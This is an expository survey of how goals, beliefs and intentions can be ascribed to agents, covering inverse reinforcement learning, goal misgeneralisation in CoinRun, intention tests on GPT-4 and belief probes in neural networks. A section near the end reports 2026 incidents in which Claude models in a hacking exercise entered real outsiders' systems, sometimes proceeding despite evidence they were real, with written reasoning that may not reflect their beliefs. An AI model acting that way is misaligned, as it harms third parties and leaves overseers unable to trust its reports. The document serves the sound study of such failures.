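*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) does not require the observer to start with a list of candidate goals. In reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward function, which assigns a number to each state, and a program learns a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. In inverse reinforcement learning, the observer has the policy, or examples of the behaviour it produces, and looks for a reward function that would make it optimal.

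The value V(s) of a state is the reward the agent gets there plus the discounted value of what follows under its policy. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, for example, a reward one step later counts for 90 per cent as much. A policy π is optimal if, in every state s, no action a leads to a better next state on average than the policy's own choice:

Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The sums run over the possible next states s′. Oh shows in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the reward in s cancels out of the comparison because the agent receives it whatever it does next.

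In the original example of the parcel robot and two rooms, one possible reward is 1 for every step when the robot is in B, empty-handed, with the parcel also there, and 0 otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying in that state forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which is 10. Holding the parcel in B is one step away and worth 9, holding it in A is worth 8.1, and standing empty-handed beside it in A is worth 7.29. When the robot is holding the parcel in A, going to B leads to a state worth 9, while putting the parcel down leads to one worth 7.29. Under the policy, the robot goes to B, so the policy passes the test in this state, and it passes in the other states as well.

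If every state has a reward of 0, every value is also 0. Both sides of the inequality are then always 0, so the policy passes again, as does every other policy. An agent that wants nothing has no reason to prefer one action to another, so any behavior is consistent with wanting nothing. The zero reward is the simplest example of what Ng and Russell call degeneracy, where a large set of reward functions all make the observed policy optimal.

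Ng and Russell's remedy was to choose a reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible, subject to a limit on the size of the rewards. This excludes the zero reward, under which no policy beats another, and turns the search into a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. But they offered it as a heuristic, and an agent's actual goal need not be the one that makes its behaviour look best by the widest margin.

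Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied agents with entropy regularisation, which rewards them for keeping their choices somewhat random. Such an agent chooses better actions more often, so the frequency of each choice is evidence of how much the agent values it. With a reward of zero, it would choose completely at random, so the zero reward no longer fits a robot that reliably delivers parcels. In a single environment, many reward functions can still produce the same behaviour. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant after seeing the agent act on the same reward with two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments.

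### When the observer is wrong about what the robot knows

All these methods require the observer to know how actions change the world. Ramírez and Geffner supply the operators, Baker and colleagues supply the maze and the penalty for each move, and Ng and Russell supply the probabilities of the next state. The observer also needs either a list of goals or a space of reward functions, and must assume that the agent chooses actions that are at least roughly the best for its goal.

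Used this way, the observer's model also serves as the agent's beliefs. In the STRIPS version, the observer assumes that the robot shares the frame assumption. Baker and colleagues state the corresponding assumption for their mazes, that the agent can see the whole environment and has accurate beliefs about it.

In the earlier example of the ring of six rooms, the robot is in A with the parcel and wants to take it to C. Somebody has locked the door between B and C. The observer knows this and wrongly assumes that the robot does too. There are chargers in B and F, so before the robot moves, the observer considers delivering the parcel to C and charging the battery equally likely goals. The robot then carries the parcel into B.

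If the robot knew about the lock, it would take the parcel to C through F, E and D, for a total cost of 5 including putting it down. If it moved to B first, it would have to come back, and the total cost would be 7. Δ is therefore +2 for delivery, which gives the move to B a likelihood of 0.12. The two chargers are equally near, so Δ is 0 for charging and the likelihood of the move is 0.5. The observer concludes, with a probability of 0.81, that the robot's goal is to charge.

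An observer who knew that the robot believed the door was open would use the costs in the earlier table, which give a Δ of −2 for delivery and probabilities of 0.64 for delivery and 0.36 for charging. Both observers see the same action, know the same facts about the doors and use the same formula, but they reach opposite conclusions because only one of them is right about what the robot believes.

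Further evidence may not correct the mistake. When the robot finds the door locked, it turns back and heads through A towards F. Its goal has not changed, only its belief about the door, but an observer whose model lets goals change may conclude that the robot has given up on charging and decided to deliver the parcel instead.

Later goal-recognition methods handle agents with incomplete information by planning over the agent's beliefs instead of the actual state. An observer using such a method could represent the robot's mistake about the door, but would first have to know or guess the robot's initial beliefs.

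### Why simplicity does not identify the goal

The assumption that the agent is roughly rational causes a deeper problem. People make systematic mistakes as well as random ones, so an observer has to infer both what they want and what mistakes they make in pursuing it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot separate the two.

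Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent as a pair (p, R). R is a reward function, which here assigns a number to each action in each state. The planner p maps a reward function to a policy and contains all the agent's rationality, biases and mistakes. A pair fits a policy π if p(R) = π. They assume that the observer knows π and the environment perfectly, so watching the agent for longer would give the observer no new information.

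Any reward function can be part of a pair that fits. If the planner p returns π whatever reward function it receives, then p(R) = π for every R. For the parcel robot, R could reward painting the walls, combined with a planner that ignores R and returns the policy of delivering parcels.

The anti-rational pair is more troubling. For any planner p, define its negative, −p, as the planner that does for a reward function R what p would do for −R:

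(−p)(R) = p(−R)

If (p, R) fits the policy, then so does (−p, −R), because:

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

At least four kinds of pair therefore fit everything the parcel robot does.

| Planner | Reward function | Description of the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Positive for having the parcel in B | It wants the parcel in B and is good at getting it there |
| Anti-rational | Negative for having the parcel in B | It wants to keep the parcel out of B and always does the worst thing for that purpose |
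| Indifferent: always returns this policy | Zero everywhere | It wants nothing and behaves this way regardless |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the policy does, 0 for anything else | It wants to perform each action for its own sake |

Adding rooms to the building might reveal whether the robot wants the parcel in B or merely out of A. It would not rule out the anti-rational robot, because negating both the planner and the reward function would still give a pair that fits whatever the robot did.

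An obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, a standard way to make Occam's razor precise.

1. Any pair that fits can be turned into the policy by applying the planner to the reward function, which takes one short instruction. So no pair can be much simpler than the policy.
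2. A few more instructions turn the policy into the indifferent pair or the greedy pair. These pairs are therefore only slightly more complex than the policy, and so close to the simplest possible.
3. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function takes a short instruction too. The anti-rational version of any pair is therefore about as simple as the original.

Suppose each conversion takes 100 bits. Even if the policy requires millions of bits, the indifferent pair is at most 200 bits more complex than the simplest pair that fits, and a sensible pair and its negative differ by at most 100 bits. A preference for simplicity therefore cannot rule out any of the unwanted explanations by a wide margin.

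The size of these constants depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest program, but the designer would have to know in advance which pair is sensible. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the result to "reasonable" languages, those in which the conversions are short.

They also conjecture, but do not prove, that simplicity would count against the sensible pair for a human being. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods. A sensible account of their behaviour would have to specify how strong this effect was and why it was stronger for chocolate than for wine. The indifferent pair includes the same behaviour without having to divide it into preferences and mistakes. People from different cultures disagree about what counts as a mistake,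 and even the same person judges this differently on different occasions, so the division seems to require information that the policy does not contain.

The choice of description matters to anyone who wants to help the agent. An assistant would take the parcel back to A if it accepted the anti-rational description of the parcel robot. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that an assistant with no assumptions about rationality cannot guarantee a small loss by acting cautiously. Whatever policy it follows, some reward function compatible with the evidence makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

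### Assumptions that choose between the explanations

People regularly infer each other's goals and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what agents are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observers cannot learn these assumptions from behaviour alone, because they need them to infer any goals from behaviour.

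The theorem implies that McCarthy's preference for schemes with fewer beliefs could not have excluded the anti-rational robot. His condition that a machine should mostly do what it believes will achieve its goals does exclude it, as does Dennett's assumption of rationality. McCarthy and Dennett did not derive these normative assumptions from behaviour, so the theorem does not contradict them, but it shows how much goal ascription depends on them.

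The maze experiments suggest some of the assumptions that people share. The models of Baker and colleagues predicted human judgments well by assuming that agents prefer short routes, usually choose good actions and seldom change their goals. Earlier studies they cite found that infants between six and twelve months old already expect an agent to take an efficient route to its goal. But evidence that people make an assumption does not show that it is correct for the agent they are watching.

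Observers can also assume particular departures from rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Owain Evans and colleagues, who inferred people's preferences together with specific biases, such as planning only a few steps ahead or giving too much weight to immediate rewards. An observer who allowed only for random mistakes would take a mistake repeated every day as evidence that the person wants the result. Modeling specific biases can prevent this error, but only for the biases the researchers include.

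Another approach is to learn the planner from data. Armstrong and Mindermann call one such attempt, an anonymous conference submission, "a promising first try". It starts with a flexible model of a planner that is rational apart from random mistakes, then adjusts the model to fit an agent with systematic biases. The learned planner can depart from rationality in ways that nobody listed in advance. But the choice of starting point is a normative assumption, because a search that started with the anti-rational planner could fit the same behaviour equally well.

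An observer of a STRIPS planner can avoid the problem by reading the goal formula in the program, but reading all five lines of the parcel robot's policy would not show which of the four descriptions is right.

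## Whether a learned agent's behaviour fixes its goal, 2018 to 2026

Somebody wrote the STRIPS planner's goal formula, and somebody wrote the parcel robot's five rules with a goal in mind. Nobody writes a goal formula or rules like these for a learned agent. When its policy is a neural network, the policy is a large set of numbers that reinforcement learning repeatedly adjusts so that the agent collects more reward. The designer's reward function is part of the training program, not the policy. Training selects for behaviour that earns reward in the situations that come up during training, and leaves open what the agent will pursue in others.

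Suppose someone trains a parcel robot by rewarding it for putting the parcel down in room B, and the building's only lamp hangs there. A network that takes parcels to room B earns the same reward as one that takes parcels to the lamp. Nobody could tell the two apart by watching them in that building, so someone would have to move the lamp to find out which one training produced.

### Moving the coin

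In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues ran a test of this kind on CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin ends the level and gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. The game generates its levels at random, so an agent cannot just memorise them, but in training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agent was a neural network that saw only the pixels on the screen.

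After training, the agent reached the end of each level competently. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the right. They called this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent stays capable in new circumstances but pursues something other than what its designer rewarded. This differs from the more ordinary kind of failure, in which an agent dies or gets stuck.

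An agent that ignores coins will still run into many of them, so its success rate can be mistaken for an interest in coins. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a similar agent, trained on 100,000 levels, that got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent, and the small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

The training levels affected what the agent learned to pursue. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in 2 per cent of them, the agent became much better at going for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later went for coins wherever they were. The reward function was the same in each case. *CoinRun* also describes an agent that learned to pursue the coin by continuing to learn in the new levels, without further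 information about reward.

Moving the coin showed that the agent was not pursuing coins, but it could have been heading for the end wall or just moving right. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going.

Their training also produced a critic, a component that estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimates were highest when the agent was at the wall, and the presence of a coin did not discernibly change them. An observer who treated these estimates as the agent's desires would have predicted that it would stop at the wall, but it never did.

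In another experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. The reward function does not make this choice a mistake, because the rewarded object in training had always been both yellow and a line. It is a mistake only if the designer wanted the agent to find lines, whatever their colour.

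Langosco and colleagues compare their findings with an earlier distinction in inverse reinforcement learning. Some pairs of reward functions lead to the same behaviour in every environment, for example when one is double the other, while other pairs do so only in the environments tested so far. New levels can separate pairs of the second kind, as they separated the coin from the wall, but they would not rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's anti-rational robot.

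### A belief and a goal for every behaviour

The CoinRun researchers considered a few simple goals. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) asked which of all possible combinations of belief and goal fit a given behaviour. Their framework is a mathematical counterpart to Dennett's intentional stance, and the proofs are in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025). Like Armstrong and Mindermann, they assume the observer already knows how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs.

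They describe behaviour with an object called a transducer, which consists of two things:

- a probability distribution over its next output;
- a rule that determines, for each input and each output that can occur, which transducer it becomes.

The second part makes the definition refer to itself, which is made rigorous using a branch of mathematics called coinduction. A transducer represents everything a system would do from now on but not its inner workings, so two programs that always behave alike are the same transducer.

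A policy is a transducer that takes in sensor readings and puts out actions. A teleo-environment does the reverse, taking in actions and putting out sensor readings. At each step it also emits a signal, ⊤ for success or ⊥ for no success, which the agent never sees. Let Succ(π, ε) be the probability that success occurs at least once when policy π operates in teleo-environment ε. The policy is optimal for ε if no other policy does better:

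Succ(π′, ε) ≤ Succ(π, ε) for every policy π′

If π is optimal for ε, the observer may ascribe to the system the belief that its world works like ε and the goal of bringing about ⊤ at least once. ε need not resemble the system's actual environment. Inverse reinforcement learning usually infers the reward for a known environment, but here the belief and the goal vary together.

With this much freedom, every system can be described in terms of some belief and goal. One teleo-environment, which McGregor and colleagues call "doom", never emits the success signal. All policies tie at zero there, so all are optimal, and any system can be described as acting optimally in a world where success is impossible.

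Requiring the policy to be the only optimal one excludes little more. A policy is uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment if and only if it is deterministic, meaning that its next action is never random. For any deterministic policy, McGregor and colleagues construct a "testing environment" in which it is the only optimal policy.

The parcel robot's policy is deterministic, so the construction applies to it. We can give the robot five possible sensor readings, one for each line of its policy. As long as the robot follows its policy, the testing environment emits one of the five readings at random at each step, regardless of the robot's past actions, and emits the success signal with probability 3/4. If the robot ever deviates, the environment turns into doom.

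The robot that follows its policy gets a new chance at every step. The probability that it has had no success after n steps is (1/4)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero, so it is certain to succeed eventually. Now consider a robot with the same policy except that it does nothing when it should pick up the parcel. At each step, it has a 1/5 chance of receiving the reading that leads it astray. It then has one last 3/4 chance, because the environment emits its signal at the same moment as the robot acts. Let q be its probability of success when its next action is still correct:

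q = 3/4 + 1/4 × (4/5 × q + 1/5 × 3/4)

The solution is q = 63/64. The robot loses 1/64 if one line of the policy is changed, and it also loses from any other departure, so the original policy is the only optimal one.

On this description, the robot believes that its sensors show random noise and that all hope ends if it departs from its five rules. It has no beliefs about a parcel and no desire to put one anywhere. Yet the description fits everything the robot does and would predict its every move.

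A policy that involves chance can't be uniquely optimal. Suppose the robot tosses a coin at the start to decide whether to go left or right. Its probability of success is the average of the probabilities for always going left and always going right, so at least one of those fixed policies does at least as well.

Assuming that an agent is rational excludes the anti-rational robot, but it does not exclude every absurd description. McGregor and colleagues assume perfect rationality throughout and still find such a description for every deterministic system, because they let the system's beliefs vary.

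### Updating the ascribed beliefs

The framework does cover how ascribed beliefs may change. Suppose a policy is optimal for ε, and the agent acts and receives a sensor reading. McGregor and colleagues proved that one permissible ascription is then ε updated by Bayes' rule on the action, the reading and the signal ⊥. The observer treats the agent as having learned that it has not yet succeeded, even though the agent never sees the signal and may have succeeded. They call this update rule value-laden filtering.

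They explain why with an example. At the first step, an agent either succeeds, with probability 0.9, and enters environment X, or fails and enters environment Y. It cannot sense which environment it is in. In X, action A would bring a second success, and in Y, action B would bring the first. The probability of succeeding at least once is 0.9 if the agent chooses A and 1 if it chooses B, assuming that B always works in Y. An agent whose goal is to succeed at least once should therefore choose B, which means acting as if it were certain of being in Y.

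An ordinary Bayesian would say that the agent should be 90 per cent confident of being in X. That belief also fits the behaviour if the observer rewrites the environment so that success can happen only once. The agent may then think it is probably in X and still choose B, because it has nothing left to gain in X. So the same behaviour is compatible with certainty about Y and with a strong belief in X, depending on how the observer writes down the goal.

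The updating theorem covers agents with unlimited memory but only some with limited memory. An exception is a driver who has to pass the first motorway exit and take the second, but cannot remember whether an exit has already gone by. If the driver takes each exit with probability p, the chance of success is p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2. This random policy is the only optimal one for a driver with no memory, but the beliefs the observer would ascribe to the driver do not update by value-laden filtering.

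McGregor and colleagues consider it a crucial gap that their framework cannot rank one permissible description above another. They doubt that it would often help to explain a real agent's behaviour by a belief that it must act exactly as it does, but nothing in the mathematics counts against that explanation. They suspect that a way to rank descriptions will come from bounded rationality.

The framework also cannot distinguish between two descriptions of the same facts. In an example from McGregor and colleagues, someone can believe that a jar holds seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. Possible-worlds logics have the same limitation. McGregor and colleagues think that removing it would require a much more complex framework, because the difference between the two beliefs depends on how the agent processes information.

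### Agents and devices

An observer who wants to learn something from behaviour therefore has to restrict the goals and beliefs on offer. In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Laurent Orseau and colleagues had proposed a way to ask whether describing a system by a goal is worth the trouble. Langosco and colleagues used it to define goal misgeneralisation. The observer compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of what the system did. Under the first, the system is an agent pursuing some reward function R. Under the second, it is a device that just follows some policy d. Each explanation averages over its possibilities, weighted by their prior probabilities η:

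p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d)

If both explanations are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the system is an agent is p_agt / (p_agt + p_dev).

Orseau tried this on a small grid in which each step goes up, down, left or right. There was one possible goal for each accessible square, which was to reach that square. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a smaller number means a better explanation. For comparison, a system choosing at random among the four moves scores 20.8 for any particular sequence of fifteen moves.

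| What the policy does | Score as an agent | Score as a device | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Gets lost when it starts somewhere new | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

In the second row, the difference of 15.9 makes the agent explanation about eight million times as probable as the device explanation. The policy earns little reward but clearly acts towards some goal, which Langosco and colleagues call goal misgeneralisation. In the third row, the device explanation is better, so the policy has lost its competence as well as its aim.

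The method gives sensible answers here because the list of goals is short and sensible. If the list included, for each possible path, the goal of following it exactly, the lost policy would also have a goal that fitted it perfectly, as the testing environment shows. McGregor and colleagues similarly object that the method presupposes well-defined classes of agents and non-agents. Langosco and colleagues concede that a useful prior over goals is hard to choose and that the calculation soon becomes infeasible in larger environments.

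### Would the agent act differently if the outcome were guaranteed?

Another approach is to change something in the world and see whether the system adapts. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, credit Kenton and colleagues (2022) with defining agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their environment changed in relevant ways. A STRIPS planner passes this test, because it makes a different plan if the designer tells it that the door now leads to room C. The parcel robot would go on following its five rules and end up in C with the parcel, so whoever wrote the rules would have to do the adapting. Whether a learned agent passes may depend on whether it is still training.

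Ward and colleagues used the same idea to define intention in terms of an agent's reasons for its choice. They thought BDI logics were unsuitable for learned systems because such logics usually take intention as basic and do not combine easily with statistical learning. Under their definition, an agent intended its action to cause an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome.

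The definition applies straightforwardly to the dental patient who intends the filling but not the pain. If the filling is worth 10 to her, the pain −3, and staying at home 0, then going to the dentist is worth 7.

- If staying at home were guaranteed to produce the filling, it would be worth 10, or 7 if the filling hurt there too. Either way it is at least as good as going, so she intends the filling.
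- If staying at home were guaranteed to produce the pain, it would be worth −3. Going is still better, so she does not intend the pain.

Rao and Georgeff's axioms left this question open, but here her preferences settle it.

The full definition uses a causal model, a diagram of which variables affect which others, with a formula for each. Let π be the agent's policy, π̂ an alternative, and Y a set of outcomes. The agent intends Y if, for some π̂:

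(expected utility of π) ≤ (expected utility of π̂ with Y fixed as it would be under π)

and no smaller set of outcomes would do. The second condition allows for several reasons at once. Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to reduce her tax, and no one of these would be enough by itself. She intends all three. She does not intend to receive the charity's newsletter, because removing it from the set makes no difference.

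The definition handles Chisholm's case of the nephew and his uncle because its causal model represents the agent's beliefs. But nobody has a list of a neural network's beliefs or utilities, so Ward and colleagues added a behavioural version that needs neither. The observer fixes an outcome in the real environment and checks whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, and no smaller intervention would have had this effect, the agent intended the outcome.

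Ward and colleagues proved that the two versions agree if the agent is optimal under every such change and switches policy only when it strictly gains. Few real systems meet these conditions. The behavioural version can also ascribe intentions to any system that adapts. They consider this version more appropriate the more closely a system resembles a rational agent.

The test gives the expected answers in CoinRun. When the coin is directly in front of the original agent, it still continues to the end of the level, so it did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in varied places stops heading for the end, so it did intend to get the coin. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that a complete test would have to fix every relevant combination of outcomes, which is infeasible. Strictly, they showed only that the coin was not by itself a sufficient reason for the original agent to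 run right.

They also tested GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. When a user who might be having a heart attack asked whether to chew an aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the test, GPT-4 had intended to get an ambulance there. In another case, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It gave hints until the user said the word, but continued if the user said "apple" instead.

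In a third case, GPT-4 translated a French text on making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user. But GPT-4 probably refused because the added sentence made the request look more dangerous. The sentence was supposed to hold one outcome fixed, but it also changed the evidence the model was responding to.

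The same difficulty affects the other cases. The definition compares policies, but these tests compare responses to different inputs, which can differ under a single policy. If a porter brings the parcel to B before the parcel robot has moved, the robot stays where it is. Its behaviour has changed although its five rules are the same, so whether it intended the delivery depends on whether the policy is taken to be the behaviour or the rules.

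### Scoring a goal by how well it predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measured how much a supposed goal helps to predict what a system does, rather than asking whether the system has a goal. The observer supplies a utility function and, for each level of expected utility that an agent could attain, finds the policy that attains it while being otherwise as random as possible. These policies represent agents of every degree of competence. The score is how much better the most accurate of them predicts the agent's actual choices than random guessing does.

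Suppose a robot has to choose between two doors, and U is 1 if it takes the one to room B and 0 otherwise. The most random policy with an expected utility of u chooses the door to B with probability u. If the robot chooses that door 90 per cent of the time, the best predictor has u = 0.9, and its advantage over guessing is:

1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.53 bits

A robot that always chose the door to B would score 1 bit, and one that chose at random would score 0. Unlike teleo-environments, this score provides a way to compare how well different goals explain a system.

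But a robot that always avoided the door to B would also score 1 bit, since the policy with u = 0 predicts it perfectly. The definition includes every attainable level of utility, so U and −U always score the same. A high score therefore shows that U matters to the behaviour, but the observer has to check separately whether the agent is pursuing or avoiding it. In the original CoinRun levels, "reach the coin" and "reach the end" are the same utility function, so they score the same until somebody moves the coin.

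Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully a language model uses its abilities to achieve a given goal. They first tested each model on the separate steps of a task, then used the results to predict its score on the whole task. A model with a predicted score of 80 that gets only 50, for example, is not making full use of its abilities. They found that most of the models they tested fell short in this way. This method measures commitment to a goal stated in the prompt and was not meant to discover an unstated one. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) denies that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively.

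### What did the model believe?

These definitions are useful after an accident, when people want to know whether a system meant to do harm. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) proposes an "intention quotient" for this purpose. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic faced this question with some of its own models.

Anthropic tested how well its Claude models could break into computer systems. The instructions described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration connected the models to the real internet, and in four incidents they entered outsiders' systems. In July, Anthropic reported that the models appeared to have done this because they believed the systems were part of the simulation. Anthropic withdrew that explanation as too strong in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), because it rested on what the models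 had written about their own beliefs.

The belief matters because the same actions fit different goals. Suppose a model assigns a value of 1 to completing the exercise and −h to harming real outsiders, and thinks the systems are real with probability p. It will proceed if p × h is less than 1. A model with p = 0.05 and h = 10 proceeds, and so does one with p = 0.5 and h = 1.5. The first cares much more about outsiders but is nearly sure the systems aren't real, while the second thinks they are as likely to be real as not. An observer who sees only that the model proceeded can infer that p × h is less than 1, but can't determine p or h separately.

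Anthropic tried to separate them by changing the evidence. For the most serious incident, which involved the model Claude Mythos 5, investigators replayed the record from just before the model committed to a harmful plan. When they added signs that the systems were real, the model wrote that the systems might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent, but it went ahead in about 45 per cent either way. When a message stated outright that the target was on the public internet, the model never went ahead by the original route, though in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

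The last result suggests that the model is not completely indifferent to real harm, while the earlier one is evidence against the simple account that realising the systems might be real would have been enough to stop it. The results still fit a range of combinations of belief and desire, from a model that tolerates considerable risk to outsiders to one whose written statements do not reflect the belief it acts on.

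There was also evidence that the task had influenced the belief. Investigators showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies judged that 79 per cent of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so in about 1 per cent of its steps. Anthropic called this biased reasoning. It resembles Rao and Georgeff's blindly committed agent, which rejects evidence that conflicts with its intention. An observer cannot establish such an agent's belief first and then infer its goal from it, because the goal has helped to produce the belief.

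In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Its belief about permission was decisive: when investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead significantly less often. An observer who considered only whether the model knew the company was real would have judged it more harshly than one who also considered what it thought it was allowed to do.

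Anthropic found no sign that the models in these incidents had any goal beyond the assigned task, but judged that they had pursued that task recklessly. Its investigators also compared what Mythos 5 wrote with activity inside the model's network. They found weak evidence that the model had doubts it did not express, but considered this evidence inconclusive on its own.

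## Looking for beliefs, goals and plans inside trained networks, 2018 to 2026

Anthropic's investigators looked inside Mythos 5's network because its behaviour fitted several combinations of belief and goal. A network offers more internal evidence than a brain does, because its developers can record every number it computes, rerun it from any point and change any number along the way. But the numbers have no labels, so if a network believes that the parcel is in B, someone has to find that belief among thousands of numbers and show that it works as a belief.

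### Reading a fact out and writing one in

A neural network computes its output in layers, and the numbers that a layer produces are its activations. A linear probe is a small separate program that uses these activations to predict whether a fact is true. Researchers run the network on many examples, record the activations h, and label each example by whether the fact was true. They look for weights w and a constant b that make w · h + b positive when the fact is true and negative when it is false. If the probe also works on new examples, the activations contain information about the fact in a simple form.

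The network may still not use that information. Suppose a probe can predict from the trained parcel robot's activations whether the robot is in room B, where the building's only lamp hangs. The activations may track only the room's brightness, and no probe trained in that building could distinguish that from tracking the room itself. Even if the activations do track the room, later layers may not use them.

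A causal intervention tests whether the network uses the information that the probe detects. Researchers add a multiple of w to the activations while the robot is in A, so that the probe outputs "in B", and let the network finish its computation. If the robot then puts the parcel down, the altered activations have affected its behaviour in the way a belief that it was in B would. A large enough change in any direction might disrupt a network, so careful researchers also try random changes of the same size.

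Kenneth Li and colleagues combined the two methods in 2023 on a network trained to play the board game Othello. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2025), recounts that their probes could decode whether a given square held a black tile. When they changed the activations to indicate a white tile, the network made moves that suited a white tile there.

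### When a representation counts as a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) proposed four conditions for calling something inside a language model a belief, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

- Accuracy: the decoded beliefs are mostly true on subjects where the model should know the answer.
- Coherence: the beliefs are roughly consistent, survive rephrasing, and extend to sentences built with "and", "or" and "not".
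- Uniformity: the same method of decoding works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- Use: the model relies on the representation, in the way one relies on a belief, to work out what to write.

High accuracy alone doesn't show that a probe has found a representation of truth. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained probes that separated true sentences from false ones, but their sentences contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes had detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but not more generally.

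Coherence alone is not enough, because in possible-worlds semantics every sentence is either true or false at each possible world, without contradiction. The property "true at world w" is therefore coherent even if w is nothing like the actual world, and a probe that looks only for coherence could pick out any such property.

Some evidence also suggests that language models lack a uniform representation of truth. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction separating activations for true statements from those for false ones could differ between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein call this weak evidence, since better methods might find a more complicated pattern that holds across subjects. They also think it is hard to test whether a model uses such a representation, because nobody knows a language model's overall algorithm. True beliefs would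 help a model that aims to deceive as much as one that aims to inform.

Coherence has a counterpart in the axioms for BEL, which require complete consistency and logical omniscience. An agent modelled by any non-empty set of accessible worlds meets these requirements automatically, but researchers have to measure how nearly a network meets them. The other conditions have no counterpart in the axioms, so in Hintikka's semantics an agent can be wrong about every contingent fact, and its beliefs need not affect anything it does.

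If a model has degrees of belief, coherence means obeying the laws of probability, and this conflicts with K. If believing a statement means giving it a probability of at least 0.9, a model can give 0.9 to both p and p → q but only 0.8 to q without breaking any law of probability. It then believes both premises but not the conclusion. Part of logical omniscience remains, because every logical truth has probability 1 and a consequence of a single belief is at least as probable as that belief.

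Herrmann and Levinstein left open how a model's beliefs should persist over time. They thought it might be reasonable to expect some beliefs to survive new information within a conversation, but wanted better measuring techniques before stating a condition. Scherl and Levesque's axiom determines whether a robot that picks up a parcel still knows that the door is open, but there is not yet an agreed standard for what a network should still believe in such a case.

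### Why goals are harder to find

Chalmers set a more ambitious target, thought logging, which would list a system's beliefs, goals, probabilities and other attitudes as they change. His sample log for a chess program records the goal of winning, a judgment with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move.

Chalmers calls for "propositional interpretability", which identifies whole statements and the system's attitude to each, because a list of active concepts would leave both unclear. If "parcel" and "room B" are both active in a robot's network, the network may represent the parcel as being in B or as not being in B, and it could believe, want or merely suppose either one. Chalmers allows generalised attitudes that do not require a mind, so even a thermostat can have a representation of the temperature and a goal.

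Closure under consequence is a problem here too. A system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, so a complete log would be infinite. Chalmers suggests recording only the judgments that are active at the time, or the most significant ones. McCarthy had ascribed only three beliefs to his thermostat for a similar reason.

Current methods detect beliefs more easily than goals. To train a probe for "the parcel is in B", researchers can check where the parcel is and label each example, but to train one for "the robot wants the parcel in B", they would already have to know what the robot wants. As Chalmers notes, it isn't obvious how to extend probing to goals without independent information about them. Also, if a robot has had the same goal throughout its training, its activations may not vary with that goal. The goal may exist only in the weights, the fixed numbers that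 determine how each layer computes the next.

Some models also write out their reasoning, which may include goals. Chalmers regards this written reasoning as an incomplete and often inaccurate record of what the network computes. Anthropic had the same difficulty with its own models' statements.

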